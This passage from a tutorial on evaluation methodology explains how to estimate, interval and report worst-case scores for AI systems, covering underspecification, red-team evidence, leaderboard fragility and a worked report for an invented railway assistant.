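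The evidence is mixed for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases, because paraphrases did more damage on FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, a set of student essays, the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of the unchanged copies, so the low figures after layout changes (35% to 52.5%) may have little to do with layout. Most tests also used only about ten items.

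On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge missed 5 of the 16 agent transcripts that the researchers had altered to break the marking rules. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 11% to 59%. This result is enough to show that an evaluator should test the judge, but the interval is too wide to help choose between judges.

### Confirming the minimum on fresh items

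To remove the effect of bad luck from a worst-configuration score, the evaluator can pick the configuration on one set of items and score it on another:

1. Before the run, split the items at random into two halves, keeping all variants of an item in the same half.
2. Find the lowest-scoring configuration on the first half.
3. Score that configuration on the second half.
4. Repeat with the halves swapped, and average the two fresh scores.

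In the example with 26 equally good configurations, the fresh scores average 0.80, which is correct. If the configurations really differ, the evaluator may pick one that is bad but not the worst, so the fresh score tends to be slightly above the true minimum. The fresh score belongs in the report beside the original minimum.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate version for the opposite problem, in which developers search for the best prompt and then report its score. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, repeatedly split a separate set of items, and use one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other to score them. Evaluators can't simply reverse the method to find a minimum, because the result would be closer to a mean. The method's guarantees require weights that change smoothly with the scores, and at the setting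 used in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 0.80 gets only about 1.65 times the weight of one that scores 0.30.

### A confidence interval for the worst case

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the items in the test. The evaluator has to draw whole items, keeping each item's results under every variant and configuration together. Treating 25 paraphrases of one question as 25 separate questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even if the correlation between paraphrases is only 0.1, 1,000 prompts made up of 40 questions with 25 paraphrases each provide about as much information as 290 independent prompts.

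Sampling error is easy to estimate for an item-level worst-case score. Once the evaluator has reduced each item to a single 1 or 0, the score is an ordinary average over items, so the usual confidence interval applies. For Phi-4's 38.2% on 500 GSM8K problems, the 95% interval is about 4.3 points either way. It doesn't account for faulty variants or judge errors.

An interval for a minimum over configurations or groups is harder to calculate. A common method, which *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) applied to groups of patients, takes the worst score within each resample and uses the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. But resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy, which lowers the minimum further. In the example with 26 equal configurations and separate items, the true minimum is 0.80, but the observed minimum averages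 0.72 and the minimum within resamples averages about 0.69.

Xu and colleagues correct for this with resamples that are smaller than the full test. Adapted to configurations, the estimated bias from *B* resamples of *m* items out of *N* is

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B}\bigl(a_r(c_r)-a(c_r)\bigr),$$

where *c_r* is the lowest configuration in resample *r*, *a_r* is its score there and *a* is its score on all items. The result is normally negative, so subtracting it raises the reported minimum. Xu and colleagues set *m* to *N* to the power 0.9, or 219 items out of 400. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the rest. The average error in the top model's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They designed the method for ranking models, so evaluators would need to test it on configurations first, and it can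 overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise.

For a pass-or-fail decision, the evaluator can skip the correction and calculate the two ends of the interval separately. The lower end is the lowest of the configurations' ordinary lower limits. This is safe for any number of configurations, because the true worst configuration is one of them and taking the lowest limit can only make the result more cautious. The upper end needs an adjustment, because each extra configuration is another chance for an unluckily low score. A simple adjustment is to divide the allowed error by the number of configurations.

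The invented FareHelp example has 400 items, 12 configurations and a threshold of 75%. The lower limit is 1.96 standard errors below the lowest score, and the upper limit is about 2.87 standard errors above it. FareHelp would therefore pass with a lowest score of 79% or more and fail with one of about 68% or less. A lowest score in between would leave the claim unresolved.

### What a clean safety test says about rare failures

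Evaluators often find no failures in safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence this provides. If a system fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, has a 59.4% chance of finding no failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
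|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

If 520 prompts produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur recommends publishing this limit instead of reporting only that there were no failures. The limit holds only if the prompts are independent, and only for the kinds of prompts in the test.

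A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence with fewer attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that harm occurs once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe systems, its failure would raise the odds only by half. A campaign of 100 connected attempts counts as only one trial. To know these success rates, testers have to try the campaign on systems they already know to be safe or unsafe, which few developers report doing.

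### What changes when test runs get cheaper

Larger samples, more configurations and repeated runs cost money, so evaluators look for savings. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (August 2026), El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues tested whether such savings change the results. They ran three open-weight models on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, and BBQ-V, a version with images.

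Processing more questions at once changed accuracy by at most 0.35 points. Storing the model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 changed it by at most 0.75 points, but every run used 1.79 to 4.26 times as much energy. With 4 bits, accuracy fell by 2.40 to 7.05 points in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

Accuracy on some groups of questions changed by more than the average. The 4-bit version of Gemma-4-12B lost 7.05 points on BBQ overall, but it lost 14.40 points on questions that contained enough information to answer and gained slightly on the rest. For the two Qwen models, most of the loss was on questions that lacked enough information. An evaluator who used the 4-bit version to find the worst group could therefore pick the wrong one.

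El Kady and colleagues drew five subsets at each of two sizes, half the questions and about an eighth. Using fewer questions saved energy almost in proportion, but results varied more between the smaller subsets in all 18 comparisons. For Qwen3-VL-30B on BBQ-V, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.82 to 2.91 points. The bias in the minimum grows with the noise in each score.

Runs that use fewer items or lower precision are safer for searching than for reporting. An evaluator can use them to find several low-scoring configurations, then rerun those and the reference on the full set of items at normal precision. The reduced runs may still miss the true worst configuration, so the report should include their settings in the stated search budget.

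## What the gap says about credibility

Readers can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether a headline score is reliable. The reason to look beyond the headline score is a weakness in how developers train and test models.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same held-out score. The score then can't show whether the model learned what the developer intended.

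The simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not *β* and *D* separately. A rate of 0.1 per day fits both *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.15 with *D* = 20. About 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 30% with the second. A forecaster who checked only the early counts would rate both models equally good.

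D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed.

| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
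| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Everyday objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on altered ones. The drop in mean accuracy shows that pixelation is hard for this kind of model, but the spread means that a copy's response to pixelation depends partly on chance in training. An evaluator who tests a single model sees only the drop. A developer who retrains the model with another seed therefore needs to repeat the stress test, even if the held-out score hasn't changed.

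Some failures have causes other than underspecification. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so using them improved the held-out score, and retraining with another seed would probably not have removed the fault. When underspecification is the cause, a developer may be able to retrain with different seeds and pick a better copy without losing held-out accuracy.

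Held-out scores still help predict performance under new conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models and found a strong correlation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data. Exceptions included some artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue images. This finding is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared models with almost identical scores, because Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones. A model that leads by ten points on held-out data will probably lead elsewhere too, but a lead of a tenth of a point is very weak evidence of that.

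Language models also show the effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied much more on stereotypes than others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Larger models may therefore have less of this problem, but the study compared word predictions, not performance under stress.

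### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of test to reveal differences that held-out scores hide:

- A stratified test splits the ordinary test set into groups and compares the scores. They split photographs of skin conditions by the patient's skin type.
- A shifted test changes the whole test set and measures the new average. They gave ten classifiers of eye disease, identical except for the seed, images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The classifiers' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set.
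- A contrastive test changes individual inputs and compares the results. They replaced "a doctor" with "a man" or "a woman" in the same sentence and measured how similar a model rated the versions.

A worst-group score summarises a stratified test, a worst-configuration score summarises a set of shifted tests, and an item-level worst-case score summarises a contrastive test. D'Amour and colleagues studied variation between models and did not take minimums over a declared space, but their work supports worst-case reporting by showing why a held-out average is not enough.

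### What a small gap assumes

Suppose FareHelp, the invented assistant for railway staff, has a headline score of 84% and a worst-configuration score of 81%. To conclude that staff can expect roughly 84%, the evaluator needs enough items, a thorough search and four further premises:

1. The declared space includes the conditions that the claim covers.
2. The variants really differ from the originals, and the answer key is right for all of them.
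3. The scoring works equally well in every configuration.
4. The headline score is far enough above chance to have room to fall.

Coverage is the hardest to establish, because robustness to one change is weak evidence of robustness to another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave them a dozen stress tests. Scores on different tests were mostly only weakly correlated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. Models that did well on spelling errors, for example, were hardly better than others on antonyms. In vision, too, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) concludes that predicting how methods will rank on new kinds of data is still far from easy.

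Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, report that the next two premises failed in their own work. They tested two open-weight models on five safety benchmarks, using 200 items from each. One program was supposed to change the option labels, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the change. On two benchmarks, every "changed" prompt was identical to the original, so no model could have shown a gap.

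Another error was in the scoring program, which decided whether a model considered a text toxic by looking for certain answer words among the 50 most probable next tokens. For most items, none of those words appeared, so the program assigned the same default label. Changes to format and wording therefore appeared to have exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues had introduced this error while fixing an earlier one, and found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

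For the last premise, they require the original score to be at least two standard errors above what a trivial strategy would achieve. On 200 three-option questions, that means about 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

A large gap is credible with less coverage of the test space than a small one. If FareHelp's claim covers every wording in the space and its score falls to 60% under one of them, the claim fails regardless of the scores under the others. The evaluator only has to show that the claim covers that wording, that the reference answers are correct and that the scoring worked.

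### Four explanations for a gap

The invented results below come from four assistants that answer four-option questions, so guessing gives 25%.

| Explanation | Headline score | Worst-configuration score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system | 84% | 81% | 3 points |
| Weak system near chance | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Space that is too easy | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| Invalid variants | 84% | 52% | 32 points |

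The chance level shows that the weak system had almost nothing to lose.

The evaluator can tell the sound system from the one in the easy space by running an assistant with known weaknesses through both test spaces. Suppose this assistant loses 20 points in the first space, which uses wordings from real enquiries, and one point in the second, which only adds blank lines. The first space can detect fragility, so a three-point gap there is good evidence for the 84%, whereas almost any system would have a small gap in the second.

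In the last case, someone reworded "off-peak ticket" as "cheap ticket", which also covers tickets with other rules. The assistant answered the new questions correctly but lost marks because the answer key hadn't been updated. If ticketing specialists remove the faulty questions and the gap shrinks to four points, most of the original 32-point gap came from faults in the test. If the gap stays near 32 points and the scoring is also sound, the assistant is fragile.

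Invalid variants can also hide a gap. If a rewording changes the right answer but the answer key stays the same, a system that ignores the changed detail is still marked correct.

### A zero difference on a bias test

In their audit, Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on BBQ, a test of social bias, and swapped the demographic groups in the questions. The score did not change, which is consistent with opposite conclusions.

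On many tests, this zero would suggest that the benchmark is broken, since changing what it is meant to measure had no effect. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when only the group changes, so the zero could also mean that the model is perfectly fair. Qwen's original score was 34% on three-option questions, less than one point above chance, so it may instead have been unable to do the task and repeated its choices whichever group the question named.

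Further analysis of that zero cannot separate these explanations. Li and colleagues want each benchmark labeled with whether a good model's answers should change or stay the same. An evaluator can go further and include both kinds of variant. A model that ignores the question keeps its answer in both cases, while a capable and fair model keeps its answer when the group changes but revises it when the facts change.

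Li and colleagues also propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone uses it as evidence. None of their ten results passed all six, and none could have, because two of the checks were only proposals. Their study shows that such errors happen in practice, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### The model, the benchmark or the claim

A large gap can discredit the model, the benchmark or the published claim. It discredits the model if the model fails valid, fairly scored questions in conditions it is supposed to handle.

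The benchmark is at fault if its score depends on something other than the ability it is meant to measure. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from scoring by probability or from rigid answer matching, which rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When a language model judged the replies instead, scores varied much less and model rankings were more consistent. If a gap largely disappears when people mark a sample of the replies, the original scoring rule caused most of it.

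Psychologists similarly expect two versions of a personality test that differ only in surface wording to give the same result, a property called parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats the effects of option labels and word order on language models as failures of parallel-forms reliability. When a test fails in this way, its score reflects both the trait and the form of the test.

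A benchmark can also be wrong without producing any gap. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. In Li and colleagues' first analysis, Mistral-7B scored 99% on it because the software had marked the more stereotyped sentence as correct. The model was choosing the stereotype almost every time, but the score looked like an excellent result for fairness. A small gap would only have made readers more confident in that wrong conclusion.

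Sometimes the model and the benchmark are both sound, but the claim is too broad. A model that scores 88% with lettered options and 50% with numbered ones may suit a product that always uses letters. The developer can report 88% as the model's accuracy on questions with lettered options, but not on multiple-choice questions in general.

### Testing the claim to be state of the art

Claims to be the best need evidence of their own, because two models can both have small gaps while the lead of one over the other depends on a few tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a position paper, proposes three tests for a model that leads another on average:

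- Effect size: the average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks, should be above 0.2.
- Win rate: the leader should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Breakdown point: reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Suppose model A beats model B by 30 points on one task and loses by 2 points on each of nine others. A leads by 1.2 points on average, but its effect size is about 0.12 and its win rate is 10%. Removing the one task A wins puts B ahead, so A fails all three tests. The breakdown point is itself a worst-case measure, because it is the smallest removal that overturns the result.

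Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or among 14 models where a leaderboard had fewer than 20. A comparison counts as fragile if the leader fails at least one test. The table shows six of the ten leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
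| LiveBench (language models) | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| VBench (video generation) | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena Binary (data tables) | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Across all ten leaderboards, about 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile. The two TSFM-Bench rows use the same models and data, but squaring the errors raised the fragile share from 62% to 75% because it gives more weight to a few very bad forecasts. On HELM MMLU, fragility was highest among the top ten models, where claims to be the best are most common. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven made little difference.

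These rates depend on the thresholds, and failing any one test is enough to count as fragile. Oh does not claim that the thresholds are the only correct ones, but varying them one at a time never brought the HELM MMLU rate below 30%. The paper also leaves open the possibility that a leader with a low win rate is a specialist with a real advantage. The results are strong evidence against using the phrase "state of the art" without qualification, but weaker evidence that the leading models are no better than their rivals. Oh recommends more exact wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", reported with the win rate and effect size.

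### Averages against worst cases

Oh accepts that average scores help people choose good models. Users also experience a system mostly under ordinary conditions. If FareHelp answers 10,000 questions a month and all errors are about equally harmful, raising its average accuracy by five percentage points prevents 500 errors a month, regardless of how it performs in a configuration nobody uses.

How much the worst case matters depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a share *q* of real use happens under the worst configuration and the rest under conditions like the reference. With a headline score *H* and a worst-configuration score *W*, the expected accuracy is

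$$(1-q)H + qW.$$

If one system scores 90% and 60% and another scores 80% and 75%, the first gives more correct answers as long as *q*, the share of enquiries that use the difficult wording, is below 40%. A buyer who knows that this share is only 5% should choose the first system if all errors are equally serious.

Critics of worst-case methods also object that they reward excessive caution. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) note that training against worst-case changes can reduce ordinary performance too much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same tendency in other worst-case approaches, such as those in control engineering. Publishing a minimum score doesn't change a model, but developers who compete on that score may accept a lower average to raise it. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since D'Amour and colleagues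 retrained a model that predicts kidney injury without the time stamps on patients' records, which were an unreliable clue, and its held-out performance stayed the same.

The minimum can also depend on a single badly written test, in which case improving every other configuration won't change it.

The argument for reporting worst-case scores is strongest when failures are severe. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had models answer each of 60 clinical cases ten times. Its "Worst@k" score takes the lowest mark among *k* of those answers and averages it over the cases. Nine good answers don't help a patient who receives the dangerous one. An average can also hide which choices are dangerous. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) constructs a data analysis in which the choice that matters least on average can do the most damage.

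Attackers also push *q* towards 1, because they look for the worst condition and keep returning to it. Before a launch, the developer often doesn't know *q*. An average over the test space still weights every condition, usually equally, without evidence that real use follows those weights.

A tail mean, which averages the worst results, is a compromise because it reflects bad results without depending entirely on one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the mean of the worst 20% of runs alongside the minimum and the share of runs that reach a required score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends both worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. Robey and colleagues apply a similar idea to training, asking for robustness to most changes rather than all. But a tail mean can hide a single catastrophic condition, so it should not replace the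 minimum where one failure could cause serious harm.

### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance is the lowest worst-case score, or the largest gap, that a user can accept. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to match the measure to "the cost structure of errors", and the same principle can produce a number. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one, both compared with not using the system. At accuracy *a*, the system is worth using if *ab* is greater than (1 − *a*)*c*, which means

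$$a > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a correct answer from FareHelp saves two minutes and a wrong one wastes six, the system needs an accuracy above 75% to save time overall. With a headline score of 84%, the railway can accept a gap of up to nine points. If a wrong answer leads to a 38-minute dispute, the required accuracy rises to 95%. The headline score is below that, so the system would fall short even with no gap.

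The limit should therefore apply to the worst-case score first, and the acceptable gap follows from it. Two systems can have the same ten-point gap, but one that falls from 95% to 85% passes the 75% limit and one that falls from 84% to 74% fails it.

The formula treats all wrong answers alike, so if a few kinds of error are far more serious, they need a separate limit. Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions a year and its operator will accept one dangerous reply a year on average. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, the evaluator would need about 300,000 independent tests without a dangerous reply. FareHelp's planned 4,800 replies are far too few, and they aren't independent because they reuse the same 400 questions.

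No single threshold could suit every system, because costs and test spaces differ. A ten-point threshold, for example, is easier to meet over two configurations than over 26. Li and colleagues call their thresholds engineering choices and suggest deriving thresholds from what users of the evidence need to detect. The chosen threshold then goes into the declaration as part of its decision rule.

Whoever sets the tolerance also has to decide whose interests to consider. FareHelp saves time for the railway's staff, but its mistakes may leave passengers with the wrong ticket or a penalty fare. If the railway considers only staff time, it will accept a lower worst-case score than its passengers would.

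## Writing the report

A worst-case score is useful to outside readers only if they can check it, so the evaluator has to publish the plan made before the test, the settings that produced each score and the marks for individual items.

### What the reader needs

The report should give the date of the declaration, the date of the first run and every deviation from the plan. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, is a useful model because it has a time-stamped public plan and lists its deviations in a separate section. However, its stated time stamp shows only that the plan came before the preprint, and a worst-case report needs a declaration made before the first score.

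The evaluator needs to state which reference configuration produced the headline score, which kind of minimum the report uses, and which condition produced that minimum. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes sample text that does this for a highest score, which is the worst case when a test measures a dangerous ability. The sample gives a mean of 47.3% and a best run of 68.8%, and explains that the best run used a prompt with a more academic tone. A reader can then repeat that condition or judge whether it is likely to occur.

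The evaluator also publishes the exact rule used to score each reply, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends. Verma's experiment with three extraction rules shows why publishing the prompt alone is not enough.

A report should give each interval's confidence level and say which kinds of variation the interval covers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, distinguishes variation between questions, between repeated runs, and between prompts or scoring methods. Its intervals cover only the first kind, and it states that it did not test other prompts. In a worst-case report, the declared space accounts for some of the variation between prompts, but the evaluator still has to say whether the intervals include variation between repeated runs.

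Finally, the reader needs the number of tests, the search budget, a list of excluded variants with reasons, and a file of item-level results.

### A complete short report

The report below follows the declaration for FareHelp, the invented assistant for railway staff, and uses a new set of invented results.

FareHelp version 3.2, worst-case report, 6 October 2026

FareHelp correctly answered 86% of 400 questions about ticket rules in the reference configuration and 72% in the worst of 12 configurations. The test did not settle whether FareHelp answers at least 75% correctly in every configuration.

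| Measure | Correct replies | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 344 of 400 | 86% | 82.6% to 89.4% |
| Mean over all configurations | 3,888 of 4,800 | 81% | 78.4% to 83.6% |
| Worst-configuration score | 288 of 400 | 72% | 67.6% to 78.4% |
| Item-level worst-case score | 196 of 400 | 49% | 44.1% to 53.9% |

The worst-configuration score is 14 points (95% interval 7.6 to 18.4), or 16%, below the headline score. Guessing would score 25%.

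| Wording | Options as written, letter only | Options as written, brief reasoning | Options reversed, letter only | Options reversed, brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% (reference) | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Plain English | 84% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Formal | 77% | 79% | 72% (worst) | 76% |

1. Declaration: version 1.0, frozen on 1 October 2026. The first run was on 2 October. The railway's audit office holds a copy.
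2. Search: the evaluator ran all 12 configurations once on every item, for a total of 4,800 replies. No runs are missing.
3. Scoring: as declared. Of the 112 wrong replies in the worst configuration, nine were refusals or unreadable.
4. Excluded variants: before the freeze, the ticketing specialists rejected 23 of the 800 reworded questions, and the evaluator rewrote them. Nobody removed a question after scoring began.
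5. Deviation: the supplier's software ignored the fixed random seed. The evaluator therefore ran the reference and worst configurations twice more. Over three runs, their scores ranged from 85.5% to 86.5% and from 71.5% to 73%. These extra runs are exploratory, and the tables use only the first run.
6. Fresh items: the evaluator split the items at random into halves, and the same configuration was worst in both. Its score on fresh items is therefore also 72%.
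7. Intervals: they cover the choice of questions, but not variation between repeated runs.
8. Item-level results: a public file lists the item, configuration, reply and mark for each of the 4,800 replies. The test file matches the hash published with the declaration.
9. Independence: the railway paid the evaluator, and the developer had no vote on the declaration.
10. What the results support: on questions like last year's staff enquiries, FareHelp's accuracy depends on the configuration, and formal wording lowers it most. This applies until 1 April 2027, or until the model, the prompt or the ticket rules change.
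11. What they do not support: any claim about other wordings, other languages, failures of the search tool or deliberate attacks.

### Where the figures come from

The gap is 0.86 − 0.72 = 0.14, and the relative gap is 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163. The mean is 0.81, so five of the 14 points come from a favourable reference configuration and nine from variation between configurations.

The standard error of the worst-configuration score is the square root of 0.72 × 0.28 / 400, which is 0.0224. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 2.87 above it, using the margins already given for 12 configurations.

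The gap compares two scores on the same questions, so its standard error depends on how many items changed. FareHelp lost *L* = 72 items between the reference and the worst configuration and gained *G* = 16. With *n* = 400,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{L+G-\frac{(L-G)^2}{n}} = 0.0224.$$

Here the lower end of the interval needs the wider margin of 2.87 standard errors, because picking the lowest score tends to exaggerate the gap. The interval runs from 7.6 to 18.4 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

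The claim is unresolved because the interval for the worst-configuration score contains 75%. If the score stayed at 72%, the evaluator would need about 1,850 questions to show that the claim is false. A test of that size would need a new declaration.

Staff who ask one question get a correct answer between 72% and 86% of the time on average, depending on the configuration, so the item-level score of 49% doesn't mean that they get a wrong answer half the time. From the 12 averages alone, a reader could conclude only that the item-level score was between zero and 72%.

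### Three misleading versions of the same results

Suppose the developer's brochure lists only "worst-case accuracy: 72%". The number is correct, but a buyer might assume that it covers attacks or other languages. A rival that tested only two answer formats might also look better by advertising a worst case of 80%, although FareHelp scores 86% in both formats when the wording and option order stay as written.

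The brochure might instead say "accuracy falls by only five points in the worst case". Five points is the average drop, calculated as the difference between the headline score and the mean. The largest drop is 14 points. A reader can catch this mistake by asking which configuration produced the figure, because a minimum comes from at least one identifiable configuration, while an average is calculated over the whole space.

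The most persuasive version leaves out the four configurations with formal wording, perhaps on the grounds that "staff rarely write like that". The lowest of the remaining eight scores is 80%, and the gap shrinks to six points. The lower limit of the interval rises to 76.1%, so the 75% claim appears to hold. Every published number is correct and the shortened table looks normal, so readers can detect the omission only by checking the dated declaration, which lists 12 configurations.

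The railway may still have good reasons to narrow the claim, since it controls the answer format and the option order. With brief reasoning and the options in the order written, the lowest score over the three wordings is 79%. But somebody picked that combination after seeing the scores, so the narrower claim needs a new test.

### Extra details for agents

An agent's score also depends on its tools and on chance events during a long run. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises evaluators to record the model, harness, prompt, permissions and task versions, and to keep the outcome for every item. A report on a question-answering system could omit permissions, but an agent that may install software has a different configuration from one that may not, even if everything else is the same.

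Jarmak also recommends starting with three runs per item. In Jarmak's own test, one configuration initially led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 and had an advantage of 0.300 on one of the five tasks. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and its 95% interval included zero. The advantage on that one task disappeared because it had come from a single unusually low score. Five tasks from one author's system can't show how common this is, but worst-case reports are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Evaluators testing an agent should therefore publish the result of each run, not just the average or the lowest.

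### Evaluation Cards

If every evaluator uses a different layout, readers have to search each report for the same facts. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a common format and a public website that fills it in automatically from existing databases of results and benchmark descriptions. The format is based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators and policy staff (the paper gives the number of interviews as both 10 and 12). Only 16 of the 730 recommendations were mainly about robustness and stress testing, so the literature behind the format contains little about worst cases.

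A card shows whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how fully its benchmark is documented, who reported it, and whether other reports of the same score agree. Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The limit on reply length, which had a large effect in Verma's experiment, was missing from 95.6%.

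The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 documentation fields filled in. This figure probably understates how much benchmark designers publish, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a match were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete.

The cards also flag any result for which the highest and lowest reported scores differ by more than 5% of the scale. For QwQ-32B on MMLU-Pro, the reported scores ranged from 11.96% to 76.40%. The lowest comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which corrects for guessing, so the two figures may not be on the same scale. The calculation resembles a gap between configurations, but the lowest figure isn't a worst-case score, because the set of configurations is whatever different organisations happened to publish. The flag also ignores sampling error.

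A worst-case score would fit into the existing fields, although the format has none designed for it. The table shows one way to enter the FareHelp results.

| Part of the FareHelp report | Field on the card |
|---|---|
| "Worst-configuration accuracy" | Metric name |
| 12 configurations, declaration version 1.0 | Metric parameters |
| 72% | Score |
| 67.6% to 78.4%, at 95% confidence | Confidence interval and level |
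| 4,800 marked replies | Item-level results file, with row count and checksum |
| Independent evaluator | Relationship between evaluator and developer |
| The declaration | Preregistration link |

The minimum needs its own metric name. If an evaluator entered the 72% as ordinary accuracy, the software would treat it and the 86% as conflicting reports of the same score.

The declaration belongs most naturally in the preregistration link, but that field was empty for every benchmark in the collection. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately leave commitments made before a test to other systems. A card can therefore point to a declaration, but readers still have to check that it came before the scores. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the documentation is complete. For example, a developer could fill in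 every field in the table for the misleading report on eight configurations.

### A checklist for reading someone else's report

1. Does the report list every condition in the test space?
2. Is the declaration older than the first run, and does the report cover everything in it?
3. Does the minimum apply to one configuration, to each item separately or to a group of items?
4. Which condition produced the minimum, and could it occur in the reader's own use of the system?
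5. Did the evaluator choose the reference configuration in advance and publish the mean as well as the minimum?
6. How much of the space did the evaluator test, and what was the search budget?
7. Does the interval allow for picking the lowest score, and which kinds of variation does it leave out?
8. Who checked the variants, and did anyone remove some after seeing the scores?
9. Can a reader recalculate the minimum from the item-level results?
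10. Does the conclusion go beyond the conditions in the test?

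## How language and vision benchmarks report worst cases

Several public benchmarks report some form of worst-case score. The earliest come from image recognition and from research on data that differ from the training data. Newer ones give language models several versions of the same problem and count how often a model gets every version right. Each benchmark uses its own test space and its own minimum, so gaps of the same size on different benchmarks mean different things.

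### Attacks, groups and typing errors

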